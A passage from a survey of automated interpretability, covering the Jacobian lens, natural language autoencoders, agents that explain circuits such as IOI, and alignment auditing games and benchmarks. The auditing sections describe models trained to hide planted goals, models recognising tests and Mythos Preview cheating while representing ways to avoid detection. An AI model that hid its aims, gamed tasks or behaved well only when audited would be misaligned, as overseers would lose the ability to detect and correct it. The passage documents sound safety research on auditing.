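One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which in this case records how a model's later computation would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over a large number N of positions in text:

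J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

Applying the average derivative to an activation gives a list of words that indicate which concepts the model represents at that layer. Some positions have very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard bad groups. It then filters out spurious words.

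The lens is in some ways easier to validate than an SAE, because it has no list of features that changes with the random seed and no explainer model that can mislabel them. Researchers can also test it on questions with a known intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model probably has to represent Texas, so the lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds such steps more reliably than earlier versions, but they call the results preliminary. A missing word is harder to interpret, because the model might not be representing the concept or the lens might have failed to show it. Filtering could also hide mistakes if researchers choose the filter after seeing the results.

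Natural language autoencoders are probably harder to validate than short labels. They can produce several sentences about one activation, which gives people more claims to check. There are also fewer ways to test a description of one activation than a label, which can be checked against any text. Autoencoders learn by reconstructing their input, and Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an autoencoder can do this well even when most of its features are wrong. The text might contain enough information for another network to reconstruct the activation and still mislead a human reader, a worry that OpenAI's researchers already had about labels in 2023.

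The random-network control applies to both methods. If a method gives fluent, sensible descriptions of a network with random weights, the descriptions probably come from the input text or from the model that writes them, and there is no good reason to trust similar descriptions of a trained network without further evidence.

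## Agents that run experiments on a model's components

Unlike a one-shot pipeline, an interpretability agent can learn that its first idea is wrong and try another. Agents that revise SAE labels do this narrowly, because they can only try new text on one feature. Other agents can also change a network while it runs, and researchers have tested these mainly on describing single neurons and explaining the parts of a circuit that people had already found.

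### How an agent investigates one component

A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and the circuit has become one of the best-known results in the field.

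The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives one component of a circuit, 20 prompts for the task and a few initial measurements. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses about what the component does, and requests experiments to decide between them. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results. The loop ends when the agent writes a final hypothesis instead of requesting more experiments.

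One of the agent's three main tools is the attention pattern, which lists how much weight an attention head gives to each earlier token. In one IOI prompt, where Gregory is giving something to Joseph, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) puts 0.81 of its weight on "Joseph". The pattern shows which tokens the head attends to but not what it does with the information.

The logit lens shows which words an intermediate result favours. It takes a vector h from inside the model and treats it as if it were the model's last step:

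p = softmax( W · LN(h) )

LN rescales the vector as the model does before its final step, the matrix W turns the result into a score for each possible next token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When the agent applied the lens to the output of head 9.9, the name the head attended to often got a probability above 0.9. But the lens can give a word a high probability even when the component has little influence on the model's answer.

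Activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons, tests influence directly. After a clean run on the original prompt, the agent repeats it with the component's output taken from a counterfactual prompt, for instance one with Susan in Mary's place, and measures

effect = P(Mary in the patched run) − P(Mary in the clean run)

If the component carries the name, "Mary" should become less likely and "Susan" more likely. If "Mary" becomes more likely, the component was probably making the right answer less likely, as two heads in the IOI circuit do. If neither probability changes, the component may have no influence, or it may have produced the same output for both prompts.

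The agent first guessed that head 9.9 might pick out the recipient of a gift, the person who isn't acting, or the name that comes first. The agent then tried sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and makes that name more likely, which is close to the published account.

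The agent also concluded that the head encodes position rather than the name, because patching did not transfer specific names. This doesn't fit its logit lens results, in which the head's output strongly favoured one name. The published circuit has two other heads that do the same job, and they could have kept supplying the original name after the agent patched this one. The report is therefore partly right, and a reader would need to know the circuit to tell which part to doubt.

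### Early agents for functions and images

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 small functions for agents to work out. Some are formulas and some edit text, for example by moving the last letter of a word one place along the alphabet. Others respond to words on a topic or look up facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region. The agent can run a function on any input but can't look inside it.

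The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed the exception. Running experiments didn't always help. On functions that respond to a topic, the agent's descriptions scored 0.56 on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.89 when it only read a fixed set of examples, and the same when it read the examples and then ran experiments. On functions that look up facts, it scored 0.78 with experiments alone, 0.74 with examples alone and 0.92 with both.

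Two of the ten fixed examples came from a list that people had written for that function, which gave the agent a strong hint. Without the fixed examples, agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. How much an agent learned depended on which inputs it thought to try. Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's output without running the function.

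Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave a similar agent more tools and had it study real networks. Their system, MAIA, investigates neurons in vision models using a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images, and edit existing ones, such as by adding antelope horns to a horse. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4 describe images without being told the current hypothesis.

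The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons or similar units from each of three vision models. Human experts with the same tools labelled a quarter of them. To score a label, GPT-4 picked descriptions of images that should activate the neuron if the label was right, another model generated the images, and the researchers measured the neuron's activity. MAIA's labels beat those of an earlier one-shot system on all three models and were often about as good as the experts'.

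The image descriptions came from the competing labels, so the test could miss anything that none of them mentioned. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but every label mentions only trains, the test images are unlikely to include a dog. Rott Shaham and colleagues also reported that MAIA still needed people to stop it from looking only for confirming evidence and drawing conclusions from a few images.

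Later papers have reused its design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) kept most of it but switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent reuse data from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of it to label concepts in images and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Six published circuits

In the six earlier analyses that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* used to check its agent, people had already found the components and sorted them by role:

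| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Name the person who receives the drink | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia 160M | The same | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Add the "O" to "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | 8 heads | 3 |
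| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | Give the colour of one object in a list | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA 7B | Say what a particular box contains | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent received the list of components but not their roles. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and the researchers repeated every analysis three times. Claude then grouped the components based on the agent's descriptions. GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each description to one of the published roles. The scores were the share of components and groups matched to the right role, and the share of components that Claude put in the right group.

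For comparison, the researchers built a one-shot pipeline that ran the same tools on ten prompts, with counterfactual prompts chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.1 then read all the results and described the component in a single pass.

Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human accounts, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot pipeline. The researchers still see an advantage in the agent because it tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, such as a version of the IOI task with companies in place of people. A score based on the final answer doesn't measure this.

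The score was also too coarse to detect many improvements in the descriptions. The judge had only two to seven roles to choose from, so a description could contain a mistake, like the one about head 9.9, and still match. In the entity tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads have the same published role, so a system that gave every head that role would be right 62.5% of the time. In the greater-than circuit, the four MLPs have one role and the eight heads have the other, so knowing the type of component is enough to identify its role. The tie could mean that choosing experiments adds little on these tasks, or that this score can't detect what it adds.

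### When the published answer is wrong

Some disagreements between the agent and the human researchers were not the agent's fault. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia 160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when the researchers checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42%. The earlier description came from the IOI task and might hold better there, but an agent that pointed out the inconsistency would have lost marks.

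The 40 entity tracking heads that share a role are supposed to retrieve the right object for the box in question. The researchers tested each head on 500 examples and found that 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object in fewer than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%. For five heads, the logit lens gave the highest probability to a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the examples. The patching results fit the published account better. Replacing any one head raised the probability of the right answer by 1% or more in at most 18% of the examples, so few heads regularly lowered that probability. The shared description may be a reasonable summary of the group but wrong about many of the heads in it.

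The list of components can be wrong as well. Researchers often test a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves as before. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that this also changes the conditions in which the circuit's own components work. They edited human-identified circuits, including those for IOI and greater-than, to produce pairs of equal size. The test sometimes gave a higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. An agent that starts from a list chosen this way could describe every component accurately and still explain the wrong circuit.

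### When the agent already knows the answer

Claude Opus 4.1's training data included information about at least one of the six circuits. The researchers asked it to list everything it knew about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small without running any experiments. It named all 16 heads in five of the circuit's six groups and misplaced only two heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

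None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its answers were imperfect, so anyone who read only the transcripts could have taken them for discoveries.

An agent can also guess how a circuit works. Claude said it didn't recognise the entity tracking circuit, but it still described a plausible mechanism close to the published one, in which some components link each object to its box, others find the box in the question, and others copy the object to the end. A knowledgeable person could probably work this out from the task alone. Only a few circuits have been studied in such detail, and most of them copy something from earlier in the prompt, so there are few answers to choose from.

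To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers mixed noise into the IOI results:

noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result

Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the scrambled version gives that 0.9 to "store" instead. At α = 0.8, the agent sees 0.18 for "Mary" and 0.72 for "store". If Claude were reciting the circuit from memory, the scrambling shouldn't matter much.

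Both the agent and the one-shot pipeline got much worse when α was above 0.7, so their answers depended on the results. Below that level, their accuracy hardly fell. Either memory or good use of the data could explain this. In the invented example, the scrambled probability would land on a different word in each prompt while the right name would get 0.18 every time, so an agent that compared prompts could find the pattern.

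The test therefore rules out pure recitation on one task, but it can't measure how much memory helped. An agent that knows the published roles can recognise a component's role from evidence too weak to discover it. The scrambled results were also misleading, not just uninformative, and the agent was instructed to rely only on experimental results, so it might have remembered the right answer and discarded it. Giving Claude no results and scoring its guesses on all six tasks would have shown more directly what the experiments contributed.

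### Swapping heads to check the groups

The same researchers propose a score that doesn't use published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output. An attention head has one part that decides which tokens to attend to (KQ) and another that decides what information to pass on (OV). The researchers swapped each part separately between every pair of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

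distance = ½ · ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The score for a grouping, called the silhouette, compares a head's average distance a to the rest of its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The researchers averaged it over all heads, using 40 examples per task:

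| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot pipeline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The greater-than circuit isn't included, presumably because all its heads are in one group. Both systems did better than random grouping and usually worse than the published groups. The agent was ahead on two tasks and the pipeline on three, but most of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. So the two systems tied again, this time on a measure that doesn't involve GPT-5 or its choice of roles.

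The measure can help researchers choose the most coherent of several runs without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't check the descriptions. If Claude put the three heads that copy names in one group and described them as verb detectors, the score would be the same. The measure also can't detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the published IOI groups would get 0.21. The main evidence for the measure is that it tends to agree with the published groups, clearly on four tasks but not for the Pythia circuit. The same researchers say the published groups can be wrong, and they describe the measure as a proof of concept.

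### Circuits made for the test

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided published answers by using circuits built for the purpose. Their benchmark has 84 small networks with 163 components in total. Each network started as a short program, such as one that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and a compiler turned the program into a network. Further training made the weights look more natural while each component kept its part of the program, so the right answer comes from the program. The benchmark leaves out two IOI tasks because agents might remember them.

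The agent HyVE measures a component's activity, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by changing the component. If the test refutes the proposed role, the agent proposes another, up to three in all. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role, and says what the whole network does.

The four main tests differ in ways that affect what a good score means:

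| Test | What the agent explains | Source of the right answer | Ways to score without good experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Functions it can run but not look inside | The function's own code | Guess a familiar rule and miss the exception |
| MAIA | Neurons in vision models | None, since labels compete to predict activity | Make the same omission as the other labels |
| *Pitfalls* | Components of six natural circuits | Earlier papers | Remember the paper, or guess from the task |
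| HyVE | Components of 84 purpose-built circuits | The program behind each network | Guess the network's task from five examples of its inputs and outputs |

HyVE is the best protected against memorisation, but its circuits are also the least like those in a real language model. They have two components on average and carry out tidy algorithms. Khan and colleagues tested four models as the agent:

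| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks with the right task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two judge models scored each description, and the researchers kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with people's ratings of a sample. The categories are an easier test, since 44% of the components belong to the same category. Qwen got two thirds of the categories right even though its descriptions were mostly wrong.

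Testing the hypotheses helped somewhat. When the researchers removed that stage and kept each agent's first idea, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Most of the score came from looking at the component and making a sensible first guess. This is some evidence that the tie in *Pitfalls* is real, although HyVE's first guess is already based on measurements that the agent chose.

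The researchers also read the agents' work on 17 components. The three commercial models nearly always proposed an explanation that fit their observations, but they had more trouble designing a test that could prove it wrong. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its planned test checked whether the component mattered on spam words but not whether it combined information. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed, often because of ordinary programming errors such as miscounted token positions.

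Better models and tools will probably fix most of the code errors, but no one seems to have published a rerun with models released since this study. Badly designed tests may be a more lasting problem, because their code runs and returns a result that appears to support the hypothesis.

Agents also skip testing when nobody requires it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE but no fixed procedure. Claude Code described the networks' tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but its component descriptions were worse. It changed a component to test its effect in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore little evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

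Finally, the researchers tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. The paper describing that circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models they used. Three people rated the descriptions of its ten components:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
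| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Some components in this circuit look important through the logit lens but barely affect the answer when researchers change them. Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly noticed the difference, while Gemini often treated the logit lens result as proof that the component mattered. Gemini had scored highest for its descriptions of the purpose-built circuits, so a researcher who chose an agent by that score would have picked the one that did worst here. However, ten components are too few to rank the models.

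## Agents that search a whole model for hidden behaviour

An auditing agent must decide for itself which parts of a model to examine. Researchers mostly test such agents with an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it without being told what it is.

### The auditing game

Evan Hubinger's *Automating Auditing* (2021), a proposal written for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation, introduced the idea of automating the auditing game. Hubinger credits the game itself to Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. His version has three players. A judge specifies how a language model should behave. An attacker alters a model so that it breaks the specification in a way that is hard to notice. An auditor receives the altered model, but neither the original nor the training data, and describes what is wrong. The judge, who knows what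 the attacker did, scores the description. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics, and the auditor reports only that it talks about politics too often, the score is medium-low.

Hubinger let the auditor question the model as well as look inside it, because he wanted to judge interpretability tools against ordinary testing. The attacker had to plant something that testing would not reveal. He suggested building the automated auditor by training a language model on many altered models paired with descriptions of the alterations. Most agents that researchers have built since are general-purpose language models with instructions and a set of tools.

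The auditing game gives the clearest error rate in automated interpretability because the attackers know what they planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played it with four human teams in 2025, and three found the hidden objective. Four results are too few to estimate a success rate, and those teams can't play again now that they know the answer. Researchers can repeat the game with an agent as often as they like because each run starts afresh.

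This error rate covers only misses. To measure false alarms, researchers also have to give the investigators some clean models.

### Anthropic's agents of 2025

Three auditing agents appear in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal of one model, using chat, its training data and interpretability tools | 13% of single runs, 42% when many runs were pooled |
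| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers name | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and pick out worrying ones | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator played the same game as the human teams. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers first trained the target on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the investigator had to discover that the model added chocolate to recipes because it believed reward models liked this, not only that it added chocolate.

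Single runs often failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. If single runs succeed 13% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

which reaches 75% for ten runs. The pooled result of 42% is about what four independent runs would give, if someone always recognised the right answer among them. Copies of one agent tend to fixate on the same things, and in a real audit nobody can point out which of the conflicting reports is correct. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game that it used for the test, so the result may be too favourable.

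The evaluation agent's 88% is weak evidence of an ability to search, because researchers tell the agent what to test for. The red-teaming agent does search, but its 7 out of 10 depends on a person reading the many suspicious transcripts it produces. One reader of the post objected that the agents had missed deliberate underperformance on research and hard-coded test answers, which they considered among the most dangerous behaviours. Anthropic also reports that the evaluation agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours.

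### AuditBench

A success rate on one model might reflect that model's peculiarities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They made two versions of each behaviour, one trained on example conversations and the other on documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained each version not to reveal the behaviour, once with a milder method that showed only good answers and once with a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

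The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model decided any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration ran 16 times on each target.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
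| A way to make the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the agent had started (three separate tools) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text continuation, with another model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with another model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Started answers, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic red-teaming program | 30.9% |
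| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The raw-text tool did not help the agent until another model wrote the prompts, mainly because the agent never called the tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool can uncover good evidence but does not improve the agent's results.

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never raised.

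The 58.0% average also combines very different results for the two kinds of training. On models trained on documents, continuing raw text revealed the behaviour in over 80% of runs, which isn't surprising, since those models had learned the behaviour from raw text. The average therefore implies a rate of about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and strongly trained against confessing, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

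These success rates are generous in that an agent can succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong. An auditor with a real model would have to investigate all ten. The benchmark also doesn't show how often an agent would guess something alarming about a model with no planted behaviour. Such false alarms are hard to define because Llama has quirks of its own, so an agent may find a real fault that nobody planted.

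### What looking inside adds

In *AuditBench*, the best way to find hidden behaviour was to question the model in unusual ways. Five of the tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the milder concealment training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, agents' success rate was about 3.5 points lower with these tools than without them.

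The average includes some striking successes. On one of the models with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE's features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the questioning tools reached 15, so the information was available without looking inside the model. When the planted behaviour was writing code just to pass the tests, the SAE surfaced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating.

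Anthropic's own post had found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning its 2025 game. Later work weakens the finding about interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the invented Oxford documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way to search the training data. An auditor looking for a hidden aim can't count on having that data, or on the aim having come from any particular document.

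Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few sentences. They trained one of these autoencoders and an SAE, both on generic text only. This time they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the original game. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, which linked the behaviour to known reward model biases.

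Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested agents on a game, studied since early 2025, in which they search a model for hidden behaviour. Agents with the autoencoder and no access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest evidence so far that looking inside a model can reveal something that questioning it misses, but the agents with the autoencoder still failed at least 85% of the time.

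Two details affect how to interpret the gain. The researchers made the autoencoder from a copy of the target model, so it already contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents. A company could do the same when auditing its own model, but the autoencoder is better understood as a way to draw out the model's knowledge than as an independent reading. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. A version trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general, so it would not have supplied the winning answer.

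The grading rules had also changed, so a report could now win by showing from the model's internals that the model contained knowledge of the biases, without finding the documents. This is fair for an agent without the data, and the researchers fixed the rules after comparing them with their own judgements of 22 reports. But the 12–15% can't be compared directly with the 13% of 2025, because the investigator, the rules and the access to data were all different.

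When agents could search the documents that contained the fake study, the autoencoder gave no benefit, because they found the study almost at once by searching for "reward model". It did help agents that could search all the training data and mostly looked in the wrong part of it. It helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single cause, but didn't help them find many more of those behaviours.

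Activation oracles have a weaker record. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), they beat every other method on two of three tests of uncovering a model's secrets. Users then found that the oracles often give vague answers, and false ones when pressed for detail. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to oracles paraphrasing the text near an activation, which an auditor could read directly. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), four oracles answered between 17% and 65% of questions correctly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, 2026) produced versions that were easier to use but only marginally more capable.

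Anthropic's alignment team got a more discouraging result when it gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour in it and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models. Agents with a tool did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Five calls may be too few, and the transcript may already contain most of the relevant information. Still, a tool that helps in auditing games evidently doesn't always help with other questions about a model.

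*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) gives more support to methods that examine a model's internals. It directly compared ways of identifying what models had learned from harmful training material such as bad medical advice. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles both did much better than an agent that could only question the model. A method that compares activations before and after that training did better still on average, and it needed no training of its own. However, it requires the original model, which the auditor doesn't have under Hubinger's rules. A company auditing a model it has fine-tuned would usually have the original, but there may be no suitable original if the behaviour arose during the main training.

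### How planted behaviours differ from real ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones in at least one way. Researchers usually plant them with brief, narrow training, which leaves traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. Comparing the model with its earlier version can therefore quickly reveal what the training was about. A hidden aim that developed over months of varied training might not leave such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues name this as a limitation of their models.

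Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than those in real models, or simply stranger. An agent that relies on experience of how models go wrong won't look for a model that secretly optimises for 52 invented biases from a fake study. In the replayed game, agents seem to have assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they searched there and missed the documents from the first stage. That assumption might work well on a real model.

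Concealment matters more than either of these. The planted models were trained to hide one behaviour, so effectively that automatic red-teaming failed to uncover the objective of an open copy of the game's model, which Anthropic built from Llama 3.3 70B. But none of these models had to plan its concealment. A capable model with the goal of passing an audit could behave well whenever an audit seemed likely, and Anthropic has some evidence that its models already identify some tasks as possible tests. Natural language autoencoders indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check such readings against what a model represents, but they changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more or less realistic.

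### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour of a certain kind, and an auditing agent finds nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on two rates. The detection rate d is the chance that the audit finds the behaviour if it exists, and the false alarm rate f is the chance that it reports one in a clean model. If p is the chance before the audit, then the chance afterwards is

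p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

With a detection rate of 13% and no false alarms, this is 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.9), or 8.8%. The audit has barely changed anything. Higher detection rates help, but slowly:

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | One run of Anthropic's investigator, 2025 | 8.8% |
| 35.5% | *AuditBench*, chat only | 6.7% |
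| 42% | Anthropic's investigator, many runs pooled | 6.1% |
| 58% | *AuditBench*, best tool | 4.5% |
| 91% | Invented, to show what a tenfold reduction takes | 1.0% |

The table is based on the assumption that every finding leads to a correct conclusion. This makes the *AuditBench* agents look better than they are, because they always make ten guesses and never report a clean result. False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If an agent detects 13% of hidden behaviours and also raises the alarm on 13% of clean models, its clean result is no evidence that a model is clean, because that result is equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden behaviour.

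Repeating an audit helps only with behaviours that the agent can sometimes find. Eighteen independent runs, each with a 13% chance of detecting a behaviour, would together detect it about 92% of the time. But if the agent can never find half of all hidden behaviours, no number of clean runs will bring the chance that a model has one below 5.3%. The *AuditBench* agents had blind spots like this. None of the tools that read a model's internals helped them find the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, but with one questioning tool they found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Running several different methods is therefore more useful than running one method many times.

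The larger uncertainty is that the detection rate comes from planted behaviours and could be much lower for a real, well-concealed aim. An audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence against behaviours that resemble the planted ones, particularly those a model makes no effort to hide.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested that easier case with Anthropic's actual procedure. A person working with an auditing agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is one of the few tests to include harmless models, but it is very small. A procedure that caught only half of such saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight, and one that wrongly flagged half of all harmless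 models would clear both one time in four.

### Audits of real models

Anthropic has used its agents on commercial models since the audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The red-teaming agent found several behaviours that the company later described in its published assessment, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift into spiritual themes. The evaluation agent has written tests that Anthropic uses in its regular alignment work. Agents did much of the searching by holding hundreds of parallel conversations, which people would not have had time to do, and people then read the results and decided what to report.

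The published successes with natural language autoencoders in the 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview look more like assisted human research. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Researchers read the autoencoder's descriptions and saw that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In a case where Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions suggested that the model was representing ways to avoid detection.

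In both cases people already had a specific strange output to explain, which is a much easier starting point than an apparently normal model. They could also check the explanation. In the language case, the faulty data existed, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, so the word hadn't caused the switch. Anthropic treats the autoencoder's text as a source of hypotheses because it sometimes contains invented details, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Running the autoencoder on every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so a person or an agent has to decide where to look.

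## Overclaiming in agent-written findings, and standards for accepting them

An agent that runs experiments usually also writes the report, and most readers see only the report. Good experiments are of little use to these readers if the agent overstates what it found. Chenhao Tan (2025) argued in a recorded talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that agents can already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck is now reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

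### How agents' reports go wrong

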